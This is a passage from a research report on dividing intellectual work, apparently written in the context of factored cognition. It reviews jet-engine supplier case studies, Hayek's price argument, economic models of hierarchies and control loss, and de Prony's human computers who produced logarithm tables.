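*Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) draws on the same research and compares three unnamed companies that make about 90% of the world's large jet engines. One of its two cases is the external gearbox, which drives equipment attached to the engine. Gearbox technology had been stable for about twenty years and engineers understood the gearbox's interface with the engine well, so engine makers left its detailed design to specialist suppliers. By Parnas's standards, this was a good place to divide the work.

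In the 1990s, the three companies developed much more powerful engines for the Boeing 777, and the old division stopped working for two of them:

- Company A worked with its supplier as a partner and put the two development teams in the same place. Its gearbox had problems.
- Company B used a supplier that belonged to the same industrial group. Its engine performed well.
- Company C bought gearboxes under an ordinary contract. Its gearbox had problems too.

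In one of these failures, bearings seized for lack of lubrication, and two airlines had to ground their Airbus A330s. Companies A and C had both cut back their own work on gearboxes, and neither they nor their suppliers could handle the effects of the engines' greater size. "We have lost the ability to integrate them," Company C's technical director told Prencipe. Company A's experience is more worrying because daily contact, which had rescued Chrysler's windshield wipers, did not make up for the knowledge the engine maker had lost.

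The comparison covers only three companies, and Company B may have done well because of its ties to its supplier rather than its engineers' knowledge. The patent data do not settle this because the three companies' scores were nearly the same. Prencipe's index equals 1 when a company's share of the industry's gearbox patents matches its share of all the industry's patents. From 1987 to 1996, Company B scored 1.03, C 0.96 and A 0.94.

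The second case distinguishes more clearly between knowing about a component and making it. In the 1980s, digital electronics replaced hydromechanical engine controls. Company C had always bought its controls from independent suppliers and knew little about electronics, so it was slower than its rivals to recognize the change. It then built its own expertise, formed long-term partnerships with universities, and eventually caught up. Its score for control systems rose from 0.62 to 1.08, although it still made none of the components. Many of its patents concerned what the system does, not only how the parts are arranged. Company C needed this knowledge to specify the parts, test them and make them work together.

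Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, disputes part of the 2001 account, which linked the arrival of digital controls in the early 1980s to looser ties between engine makers and their suppliers. Mukai argues that electronics had been entering control systems gradually before then, and that major advances in engines alternated with major advances in controls. This is a good objection to the 2001 account's explanation for the timing of the looser ties. But if engines and controls improve alternately, an engine maker still needs people who follow both.

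The pattern seen in aircraft also appears in the chemical industry. *Problem solving and the co-ordination of innovative activities* (Brusoni and Pavitt, 2003) reports that some chemical companies outsourced their engineering without keeping expertise in the critical steps of the process. Those companies could no longer specify what they needed or step in when something went wrong.

### Survivors and other explanations

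Some established firms do survive a change of design. In the 1990s, Fujitsu bought many of its disk drive parts from outside, as its competitors did, but it kept doing research on the parts and on the drive as a whole. When a new type of read head made the parts depend more closely on one another, Fujitsu handled the change better than its rivals. Brusoni and Prencipe attribute this to the knowledge it had kept.

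Other firms have changed the structure of their products. When volunteer programmers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex, a team at Netscape reorganized it into more independent modules without changing what the browser did. At Black and Decker, a team from several departments designed a common set of parts for a wide range of power tools. Firms can therefore avoid the trap, though Colfer and Baldwin note that these teams had to work against their organizations' tendencies.

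Economists have a simpler explanation for many of the failures. A market leader already profits from the old product, and a new one would take some of those sales, so the leader has less reason to invest in it than a newcomer does. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, returned to the aligner industry to examine this idea. She found that established firms behaved partly as it predicts, but warned that testing it alone gives misleading results if organizational problems matter too. Weak incentives cannot fully explain why firms that invested heavily in the next generation still failed.

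Leading companies may also neglect a new product because it looks worse than what their customers already have. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony pursued it, using technology licensed from RCA. RCA's view of the product could explain its slow start, but not why it had trouble matching Sony's radios after they became popular. Nor does neglect of a seemingly inferior product explain Kasper's failure, since nearly half the aligners Kasper sold from 1974 on had the proximity feature, and its customers were complaining about the very problem it needed to fix.

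In *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change*, Kaplan and Henderson note that established firms are usually advised to put a new technology in a separate unit with its own processes and incentives. Such a unit may escape the old habits. But if the change is architectural, most of the firm's knowledge of the parts is still useful, and a separate unit may lose touch with the people who have it.

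Premise 2 holds up well while a design is stable. Between 1968 and 1973, Kasper's engineers reduced the smallest feature their contact aligners could print from fifteen thousandths of a millimeter to five without having to reconsider how the whole machine fitted together. But people who see enough of a machine to improve its parts may still not see that the parts need a different arrangement. Somebody has to watch the connections between the parts, and the engine companies needed people who understood components their firm would never make to do this.

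## Dispersed knowledge and the price system

Engine makers had to employ people who understood their suppliers' components, but buyers of a raw material can adjust to one another's needs by watching its price, often without knowing anything about one another. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let huge numbers of people coordinate their plans even though each knows very little. If he was right, a market economy is the largest example of people working with a limited view of the rest, as premise 2 requires. But nobody posed the problem that the market solves or divided that problem into parts.

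### Hayek's argument

Hayek was answering economists who wanted a central authority to plan the whole economy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good economic decisions depend partly on local facts, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to leave half empty.
2. These facts keep changing, so any plan based on them soon goes out of date.
3. Statistics leave many of them out, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may decide the matter.
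4. The people on the spot must therefore make the decisions, but they also need to take account of what is happening elsewhere.
5. Prices give them enough information to do so.

Suppose a tin mine closes. Tin becomes more expensive, so firms use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, and the firms that already used the substitutes cut back too. Hardly any of these firms need to know about the mine. They would do the same if the mine were still open and somebody had found a valuable new use for tin. Hayek compares them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He claims only that they adjust in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly.

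### Local facts, skills and expertise

Dispersed knowledge is knowledge of particular circumstances that many people hold in pieces and nobody has collected in one place. It differs from tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready. A shipping clerk's knowledge that a ship is half empty is dispersed but not tacit, because the clerk can easily state it. Dispersed knowledge also differs from divided expertise, as in the particle-physics collaborations. Hayek accepts that a well-chosen group of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but argues that they would still lack knowledge of particular circumstances, such as the half-empty ship.

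Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI could weaken Hayek's case by putting tacit local knowledge into a form that headquarters can use and helping headquarters process more information. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the tacit knowledge is often at headquarters already. A restaurant chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while its local managers follow a manual, so AI might instead help those managers do without the head office. Even if a baker's skill could be written down, headquarters would still need up-to-date reports on how much flour each bakery had left.

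Feeding America, a network of more than 200 American food banks, had this problem. It used to rank food banks by need and offer each truckload of donated food to the one at the top of the list. But the network knew little about what each food bank received from local donors, according to the American Economic Association. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) describes a director in Idaho who kept getting potatoes when he already had a warehouse full of them.

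In 2005 the network began letting food banks bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares, as Prendergast describes in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). It redistributes the shares every day and gives more to food banks in poorer areas. Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, later estimated that moving food to the food banks that wanted it more had raised the food's value by 21%, or $115 million a year.

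This is good evidence for Hayek, because the same organization tried both methods. But the old system gathered almost no information about food banks' needs, so a central office that collected a list of each food bank's stocks every morning might have achieved some of the same gain.

### Two workshops and ten units of tin

Suppose two workshops share 10 units of tin. If workshop A has *a* units, a little more tin is worth 20 − 2*a* per unit to it. If workshop B has *b* units, a little more is worth 12 − *b* per unit. Each workshop asks for tin until more would be worth less than the price. Somebody tries out prices, lowering them when tin is left over and raising them when there isn't enough:

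| Price | A asks for | B asks for | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

At a price of 8, the workshops ask for exactly the tin available. More tin would be worth 8 per unit to either of them, so moving some from one to the other couldn't raise the total value. If a mine closes and supply falls by 3 units, the price rises to 10, and the workshops cut back to 5 and 2. A and B make the same cuts if a third workshop buys those 3 units instead.

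Neither workshop has to report how much it values tin, but others can infer something about those values from each request. Anyone who knew that the values fell linearly with quantity could calculate them from each workshop's requests at two prices.

The benefit over a simple rule can be small. The tin is worth 124 in total when divided this way, compared with 122.5 if each workshop gets five units.

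### How few numbers are enough

In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz formalized Hayek's claim mathematically, as did Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) explains the idea with an all-knowing announcer who must prove to an outsider that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The announcer publishes a message, and each participant accepts or rejects it based only on their own preferences.

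For the tin, the message needs two numbers, a price of 8 and 6 units for A, and B gets the rest. With *N* traders and *L* goods, it needs *N*(*L* − 1) numbers, or 900 for 100 people trading 10 goods. Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter proved that every other method of checking efficiency needs at least as many. Their proofs assume that people can divide goods as finely as they like and, roughly, that people prefer a mixture of goods to a lot of one thing. The proofs also exclude methods that pack several numbers into one by interleaving their digits, because a small error in the packed number could completely change its meaning.

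Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, points out that Mount and Reiter's result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he finds most appealing, but fails under others. A bigger limitation is that the theorems are about checking an answer and do not show that traders will find the right prices quickly, or at all.

They also do not show that only a free market can work with such small messages. Chander (1983), in *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation*, examined a process based on an early proposal for planning a socialist economy. He found that no decentralized process with similar properties could use smaller messages.

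### The planners' reply

Economists had already shown that a socialist economy's prices could, in principle, be calculated by solving a system of equations. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could avoid solving them by announcing prices, then raising them for goods in short supply and lowering them for goods left over, as in the tin example. Almost thirty years later, Lange said he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second.

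Lange's first reply, trial and error, is better than his second, the computer, because managers keep their local knowledge and tell the board only how much they want. Someone would first have to enter 20 − 2*a* and 12 − *b* into the computer, and Hayek's main point in 1945 was that nobody has all of those figures. But the trial-and-error board still has to decide which goods count as the same. If it sets one price for all tin, it ignores the difference between tin at the factory gate and tin on a delayed ship.

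Lange also thought that markets were slow, prone to swings, and poor guides to long-term investment. Prices reflect current conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions, as the television industry did by creating demand for television sets.

### Where simple prices fail

One price for each item may not be enough when people want things in combination. Suppose a factory owner would pay 10 for two neighboring plots of land but nothing for just one. A shopkeeper would pay 7 for either plot but has no use for a second. The factory owner should get both. But each plot must cost at least 7 to keep the shopkeeper from wanting one, and the factory owner will not pay 14 for the pair. Adding a price of 9 for the pair would solve this.

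With 30 items there are more than a billion possible combinations, and each may need its own price. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that always finds the best way to divide such items between two bidders requires at least as much communication as sending one bidder's full list of values. The problem is much easier when the items are substitutes in a certain strict sense, because one price per item is then enough. Simple prices therefore work best where the value of one item depends little on having another, much as Simon's separate workers do best where the parts of a system interact weakly.

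Prices also work poorly for things that cost a lot to make and little to copy. Suppose a geological survey costs 100 and copying it costs nothing, and three firms value it at 60, 30 and 20. It is worth 110 to them in total, so it is worth doing. But if every firm pays the same price, the seller can raise at most 60, by selling one copy at 60, two at 30 or three at 20.

Prices also leave out harm to third parties, such as smoke from workshop A's furnace, unless somebody charges for it. And they may not help people choose a common standard. IBM's designers could not have used prices to find the right interface for System/360, because much of the interface's value came from everyone using it.

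Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices coordinate work so well. Workers usually change departments because a manager tells them to, not because the new department outbid the old one. Coase's answer is that using prices is costly, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a contract for each exchange. Firms grow until handling one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

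Coase adds that buyers of a service often cannot specify in advance what they will want, so they sign a contract that sets limits and decide the details later. He thought this mattered much more for labor than for goods. It must matter especially for research, where each result affects what people should do next.

### Prices among people with one goal

One could attribute Coase's costs to conflicting interests, since people who want the same thing have no reason to haggle. In an online debate with John Wentworth about HCH, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, similarly argued that economists' explanations of firms and market failures depend on people having different interests, and that most of the inefficiency would disappear if they shared the same interests. Wentworth replied that prices also provide information, so people who share a goal would still find them useful.

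Another participant supported Wentworth with a story about a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates were spending hours each week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends, until they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They had calculated the rate from the value they put on their own lives and the danger an infection posed to everyone in the house. The housemates had trusted one another to be honest all along, but the new system still greatly reduced the negotiating.

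The housemates did not have exactly the same goal, because each presumably cared most about their own outings. Similarly, the food banks all want to feed people, but each has its own clients.

Wentworth said he didn't usually see this use of prices in economists' mathematics, but *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) had worked out an example. In its model, every manager wants to maximize the same index of total output. Each plant manager knows the conditions in one plant, and a resource manager knows how much raw material is available. The resource manager announces a price, and each plant manager replies once with an amount. On average, this single exchange leads to as much output as having the plant managers send the resource manager everything they know. With many plants, it does almost as well as having all the managers share everything they know.

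Groves and Radner assumed a particular mathematical form for each plant's output. They also found that the best decisions did not maximize each plant's profit at a common price, so their managers use prices as information without behaving like competing firms. Nisan and Segal's more general theorem shows that any procedure guaranteed to find the most valuable allocation must also find prices that support it, even if everyone tells the truth. These prices may be complicated and differ from person to person.

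I think Wentworth was right that prices would still be useful, but Dai was right that self-interest makes them work worse. If workshop A knew how B would respond, it could ask for only 4.5 units of tin and push the price down to 6.5. A would gain 4.5 after paying for its tin, but the total value would fall from 124 to about 120.6. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, showed that procedures that account for such behavior also generally need larger messages. A shared goal removes these problems, but somebody still has to find the price of 8.

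### A price for a partial answer

In intellectual work, the closest thing to a price might be an estimate of how much a better answer to one question would improve the final decision. For example, the second of the two transit designs from the start of this report might look $5 million better than the first, but its maintenance costs could be $8 million higher or lower than expected, with equal probability. If they are higher, the first design is better by $3 million. Finding out before choosing saves $3 million half the time, so the answer is worth $1.5 million on average. If the costs could be off by only $3 million, the answer would be worth nothing, because the second design would still be better either way.

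A worker who received only that number could decide how much effort to put into the maintenance question without learning anything else about the designs. But whoever calculates the number has to know the state of the rest of the comparison and what the possible answers are. The number may also change whenever another worker reports back.

In research, people often can't list the possible answers, and a partial result may be worth nothing until somebody finds the missing piece, just as one of the factory owner's two plots may be worth nothing without the other. Ordinary buyers also can't judge an idea until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. People with a shared goal would give the idea away, but they still wouldn't know beforehand which ideas were worth looking for. Laboratories mostly pay salaries instead of pricing each answer, and somebody decides, as results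 come in, what people should work on next.

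## Hierarchies as information processors

A manager deciding what people should work on next has to know enough to choose well, but can read and listen for only so many hours a day. Herbert Simon discussed this limit in a 1971 essay on designing organizations, where he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

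*Information and Attention* quotes the rule Simon drew from this. A new computer or department saves attention for the rest of the organization only if it takes in more information that others used to receive than it puts out. An assistant who reads 200 pages of a manager's mail and writes a two-page summary saves attention. An analyst who summarizes a journal nobody was reading uses up attention, however good the summary is.

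Economists have since modeled organizations as networks of people with limited attention who compute something together. Most of these models assume that everyone shares one goal, so nobody lies or shirks. That makes them the formal models most similar to a decomposition tree, and economists can use them to estimate the losses from dividing work without office politics. They are mainly relevant to premise 2.

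### Adding forty numbers

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity. He judges an organization by how many managers it needs and by its delay, the time between receiving information and carrying out the decision. In the simplest case, the managers add up numbers, and in each step a manager can add one number or one colleague's total to a running total.

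One person needs 40 steps to add 40 numbers. Eight people can do it in eight:

1. In steps 1 to 5, each person adds up five of the numbers.
2. In step 6, four people report their totals to the other four, who add them to their own.
3. In step 7, two of those four report to the other two.
4. In step 8, one of the last two reports to the other, who now has the full total.

In general, the shortest possible delay for *N* numbers and *P* people is

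⌊*N*/*P*⌋ + ⌈log₂(*P* + *N* mod *P*)⌉.

The first term rounds *N*/*P* down and gives the time for adding raw numbers. The second rounds up and gives the time for combining the totals with any numbers left over after an equal split (*N* mod *P*). Here the formula gives 5 + 3. The eight people do 47 additions, compared with 40 for one person, because seven of them report totals that someone else has to add.

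Hiring more people cannot bring the delay down to zero. After one step, nobody's total covers more than one number, and each later step can at most double what a total covers. The largest possible coverage therefore goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, so forty numbers need at least seven steps. Twelve people are enough to finish in seven steps, and adding more would not reduce that number. The minimum rises very slowly as the list gets longer, so with enough people, a million numbers take only 21 steps.

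The fastest arrangement makes a strange organization chart. The person who ends up with the full total starts by adding raw numbers like everyone else, then gets reports from someone who has added only raw numbers, someone who has combined two people's totals, and finally someone who has combined four. Garicano and Prat (2011) explain in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* that this arrangement uses time senior people would otherwise spend waiting for reports. If the eight people instead reported to a ninth who only read reports, the total would take 13 steps.

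The method relies on the fact that numbers can be added in any grouping, and each subtotal contains all the information about its numbers needed to compute the total. Finding the largest number works the same way, but finding the median does not. Suppose one person has the numbers 1, 2 and 9, another has 3, 4 and 5, and a third has 6, 7 and 8. They report medians of 2, 4 and 7, and the median of those is 4, although the median of all nine numbers is 5. Garicano and Prat note that every model of this type starts with an operation that can be split up like addition. The results therefore show how fast people can complete a task that can be divided this way, but not how many tasks can be.

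### When work keeps arriving

If new numbers keep coming in, an organization may care more about how often it can start a new batch than about how soon it finishes each one. Garicano and Prat compare three arrangements for a very small batch, which works out as four numbers:

| | Delay | Total work | Can start a new batch every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 4 steps | 4 steps | 4 steps |
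| Two people, one reporting to the other | 3 steps | 5 steps | 3 steps |
| Two people reporting to a third | 4 steps | 6 steps | 2 steps |

The second arrangement is Radner's. The third, which looks like an ordinary hierarchy, comes from Bolton and Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994). It processes any single batch no faster than one person would, but it completes twice as many batches in the same time.

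Bolton and Dewatripont also consider specialization. People take time to absorb what others send them, and they absorb it faster if they always deal with the same kind of information. Suppose a firm has a sales file and a cost file to study each week. One person handling both spends 10 hours on each, while two specialists spend seven hours each. The specialists save six hours between them, but one has to absorb the other's findings. Splitting the work makes sense if that takes three hours, but not if it takes eight. In their model, people in an efficient network delegate only when they are overloaded.

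Reports also go out of date, and even a perfect summary is not much use if conditions have changed since it was written. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* points out that decentralizing does not always reduce delay, because a manager who is reading a subordinate's report cannot read today's figures at the same time. Garicano and Prat describe related models by Timothy Van Zandt in which firms remove layers of management as their surroundings become more turbulent.

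### Passing hard problems up

In Garicano's own model, published in 2000, the scarce resource is knowledge. Workers face problems, some common and some rare, and learning to solve each kind has a cost. Workers do best to learn the common ones and pass the rest to a manager who knows more. The manager spends time on every problem they pass on, including those the manager can't solve.

The model determines the span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to one manager. If workers can solve a share *F* of their problems, and each question takes up a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a problem, then a manager with *n* workers is fully occupied when

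*n* × *h* × (1 − *F*) = 1.

If workers solve 75% of problems and ask a manager about the rest, and each question takes the manager a fifth of the time a worker spends on a problem, one manager can serve 20 workers. If the workers learned enough to solve 90%, the same manager could serve 50.

If the manager of the 20 workers can solve 95% of all problems, the team solves 19 problems in the time it takes each worker to attempt one. All 21 people working alone with the workers' knowledge would solve about 16. Training everyone to the manager's level would raise the figure to about 20, but 20 more people would have to learn to solve the rare problems. Because the manager's knowledge serves 20 people, it is worth the manager learning to solve problems one-twentieth as common as the rarest that a person working alone would find worth learning.

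This hierarchy can solve more problems than its manager could alone, but no harder ones. Its members pass a hard problem up undivided until it reaches someone who can solve it, whereas a worker in a decomposition tree divides a hard problem and passes the parts down. A firm that works as Garicano describes is therefore weak evidence for factored cognition, even if it is very productive.

Some evidence suggests that firms work this way. The model predicts that workers will handle more problems themselves when technology makes knowledge easier to acquire, as business planning software does. It also predicts that they will learn less and ask others more when technology makes communication easier. Bloom and colleagues (2009) found evidence consistent with this in plant-level data from several countries, according to Garicano and Prat. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also report in *Knowledge-based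 Hierarchies* that a young empirical literature has so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications. Garicano co-wrote both surveys, so a more skeptical reviewer might have described the evidence less favorably.

### Two people checking the same project

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines what happens when fallible people decide which projects to approve. Suppose each screener approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. An organization with two screeners can require both to approve a project, which Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, or accept it if either approves, which they call a polyarchy.

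| | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One screener | 80% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 64% | 4% |
| Either may approve | 96% | 36% |

Neither rule is better in general. If half the projects are good, and a bad one loses as much as a good one gains, a single screener does as well as two under either rule, so the second screener's salary is wasted. If only ten projects in a hundred are good, requiring both approvals lets through about six good projects and four bad ones, while accepting either approval lets through about ten good ones and 32 bad ones. Garicano and Prat use this to explain why established firms with reputations to protect put new products through many rounds of approval and lose good products as a result.

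An organization can reduce both kinds of mistake by adding screeners. Three screeners who decide by majority vote approve about 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. Eleven approve about 99% of good projects and 1% of bad ones. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, cautions that complete reliability would take infinitely many fallible parts, and so infinite expense, but most organizations could accept 99%. A bigger problem is that real screeners may have had the same training and may overlook the same things.

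Each of these screeners judges the whole project, so the model describes repeating a judgment, as Meyerson and colleagues did when they sampled many answers for each move of their puzzle. It does not directly support dividing a judgment into parts.

### Control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that a firm's size is limited because messages deteriorate as they pass between levels. He relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one of them, a drawing of an owl became a cat after 18 people redrew it in turn, each copying the previous person's version. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's argument at length. Williamson defined control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and control loss as the rest. He held that control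 loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' aims. If so, the critics of factored cognition are right that some of the damage comes from division itself.

If each person carries out a share *α* of what the person above intended, an organization with *n* levels carries out

*α*^(*n* − 1)

of what the top intended. With *α* at 90%, six levels involve five handovers and leave 59%. A sixth handover brings the figure down to 53%. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates. Adding a level multiplies the number of workers by ten but their useful output by only nine, so at some point another level costs more than it brings in.

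A firm can reduce handovers by giving each manager more subordinates. With ten per manager, an organization with a million workers has six handovers between the top and the bottom. With 100 per manager it has three, which leaves 73% of the original intentions instead of 53%. But a manager with 100 subordinates has less time for each, and the advantage disappears if *α* falls to 81%. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* treats the number of subordinates per manager as a trade-off between wages and delay, and concludes that managers nearer the bottom of the hierarchy should have more subordinates.

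Williamson's formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 that effective monitoring could prevent errors from building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true of people who see only the previous person's message, as in Bartlett's experiments, but a manager who inspects the finished product can compare it directly with what the manager wanted. If such checks raised *α* to 99%, six handovers would leave 94%.

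Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated a superior and an honest subordinate who exchange slightly garbled questions, answers and orders. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of the ten runs they show. An earlier version of their model, in which the quality of the subordinate's answers was proportional to the quality of the superior's questions, produced no collapse. They thought this unrealistic and made answers deteriorate faster than questions, citing experiments in which people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. The change is reasonable, but the inevitability claimed in their title depends on this one assumption about how the quality of answers varies with the quality of questions.

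Tests on real organizations suggest that no single value of *α* would fit. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of controlling people. Output control, which judges people by their results, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behavior control, which supervises how they work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions. So a sales target may pass through several levels with less change than advice on how to treat customers. But the study measured how similar control methods were across levels, not how much of top managers' intentions the workers carried out.

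*Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives control loss from a mathematical theory of social influence and finds that ties between people on the same level can limit it, especially where managers have many subordinates. This works only if managers keep their influence over the people directly below them. A strict tree has no such ties, because people communicate only with those directly above and below them.

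Managers have certainly missed real warnings that got lost on the way up, but it is hard to tell from the performance of large firms how much control loss harms them. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2002) tests Williamson's broader account, in which four interrelated factors make large firms less efficient. Any of these factors could contribute to a large firm's poor performance.

### Choosing which tasks go together

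The models so far take the division of work as given, but a few others let the organization choose it. In a 1980 model by Jacques Crémer, which Garicano and Prat summarize, a firm groups its units into divisions before it knows what each unit's costs will be. Units in the same division can adjust to one another once they learn the costs, but the firm has to set transfers between divisions beforehand. Crémer shows that the best grouping makes those transfers as predictable as possible.

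This adds to Simon's idea of weak links between the parts of a system, because how much an exchange varies can matter more than its size. Two workshops that exchange exactly 1,000 parts every week can safely belong to different divisions, because a fixed schedule is enough to coordinate them. Two that exchange anywhere from none to 200 a week may belong in the same division, even though the link between them looks weaker.

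Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos (2006) reach a less encouraging result for dividing unpredictable work. In their model, people can respond to events in their own task, but related tasks then have to change too, and messages about the change sometimes fail to get through. The less predictable the events, the broader each person's job should be, even though the firm loses some of the benefits of specialization. The firms that gain most from better communication are the ones that should divide their work less, so better communication does not simply replace broad jobs.

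Communication also depends on a shared vocabulary. Garicano and Prat describe a salesperson who must tell an engineer what kind of problem a customer has, using only a few agreed terms. The terms should be precise for common problems and vague for rare ones. If two departments see different problems, each does best with its own terms, but then neither can easily pass customers to the other. The departments can either adopt a common vocabulary that suits each less well or employ a manager who translates.

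But even these models begin with a list of tasks and a known pattern of connections between them. None of them includes searchers like Marengo and Dosi's, who could not tell which components belonged together until they had seen the answer. Garicano's workers also know from the start how often each kind of problem will come up, which nobody knows for a new kind of problem.

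## Workers who do not know the purpose: human computers and secret projects

In most of these economic models, everyone knows what the organization is trying to do. But some real organizations have got useful intellectual work from people who did not understand the theory behind it or did not know what it was for. These cases are a severe test of premise 2 because they show how limited a worker's view can be before the work suffers.

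The oldest examples come from large calculations. Until the mid-twentieth century, "computer" usually meant a person who did arithmetic for a living, and many of these people knew little mathematics.

### Logarithms made like pins

When revolutionary France adopted decimal measures in the 1790s, reformers also wanted to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees. This required new trigonometric tables, and the government asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of its land survey, to produce them. He did not expect to live long enough to finish by the usual methods. Then, as de Prony recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a speech from 1824, he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. He set up three sections:

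- Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers.
- Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to fill in the top line of each worksheet.
- The computers filled in the other 99 lines using only addition and subtraction.

The computers had to be able to add, subtract and write legibly. Each did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. The finished tables contained about 2.3 million numbers, and at most 1% of them came directly from formulas.

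### The method of differences

The computers could do so much with addition because of the method of differences. In 1822 the English mathematician Charles Babbage demonstrated it on a small calculating machine with the formula *x*² + *x* + 41:

| *x* | *x*² + *x* + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
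| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |

The first differences are the gaps between successive values, and the second differences are the gaps between successive first differences. For this formula, the second difference is always 2. A computer who receives the top line (41, 2, 2) can add 41 and 2 to get the next value, 43, and add 2 and 2 to get the next first difference, 4. Repeating these two additions fills in the rest of the table without any squaring. The Computer History Museum's *How it Works* explains that the same approach works for any polynomial, with more columns of differences for higher powers.

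Differences also expose mistakes. Suppose somebody copies out the values for *x* = 0 to 8 and writes 67 instead of 61. The second differences, which should all be 2, become

2, 2, 8, −10, 8, 2, 2.

An entry that is too high by *e* raises one second difference by *e*, lowers the next by 2*e* and raises the one after that by *e*. Here the changes are +6, −12 and +6, so the middle entry is 6 too high. A clerk who had never seen the formula could find the mistake and correct it.

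A slip in addition looks different because it carries forward. If a computer adds 53 and 8 and gets 62, every later value is 1 too high. Comparing the last value on the page with one calculated beforehand from the formula reveals the error. *Babbage's Letter to Sir Humphry Davy* argues that if the last number agrees, the whole page must be correct. That is reasonable for a machine, but a tired person can make two slips that cancel out.

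Logarithms are harder, because none of their differences is exactly constant. De Prony's computers treated one difference as constant over a short stretch, typically 200 numbers, and then started again from freshly calculated values. Suppose a computer starts with the logarithms of 100, 101 and 102 and keeps the second difference fixed. Ten steps after 100, the logarithm of 110 comes out as 2.04130 instead of 2.04139. Every addition is correct, so the computer cannot see the error from the sheet. Someone who understands the formula has to decide how many steps can safely be taken before restarting.

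### How well did it work?

De Prony had everything calculated twice by people working separately, and the second section compared the results. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, examined the two surviving sets of manuscripts. Apart from the logarithms of the first 10,000 numbers, they are nearly identical, and an error in one almost always appears in the other. Roegel thinks that when two sheets disagreed, somebody had one of them redone until they matched.

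Agreement between computers was weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed. According to an 1834 account that Roegel quotes, three or more of de Prony's computers sometimes returned the same wrong number. This can happen without copying if a calculation has a step that people easily get wrong. For example, two people separately computed the position of the star Chi Cephei for an astronomical catalogue and made the same mistake. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error, recalculated the position and at first got the same wrong answer.

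The instructions were also vaguer than "only add and subtract" suggests. On some sheets the computers rounded each difference before adding it, while on others they carried an extra digit and rounded later. Starting from the same correct values for 10,000, the two methods give a logarithm of 10,200 ending in 6204 or 6186, when it should end in 6192. These are the last four of 14 decimal places, and de Prony wanted only 12 to be right, so the discrepancy did little harm here. But even addition needed more exact instructions than the project's mathematicians had realized.

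De Prony claimed in his speech that the computers with "the most limited intelligence" made the fewest errors. This is weak evidence that understanding can interfere with the work, because he said it about thirty years after the event and gave no error counts. His memory for numbers was also poor. In 1824 he said the third section had 70 or 80 people, and in 1832 he said it had 150 to 200, but a staff list from late 1795 names only 18 computers and checkers. Roegel doubts that there were ever more than 20 or 25.

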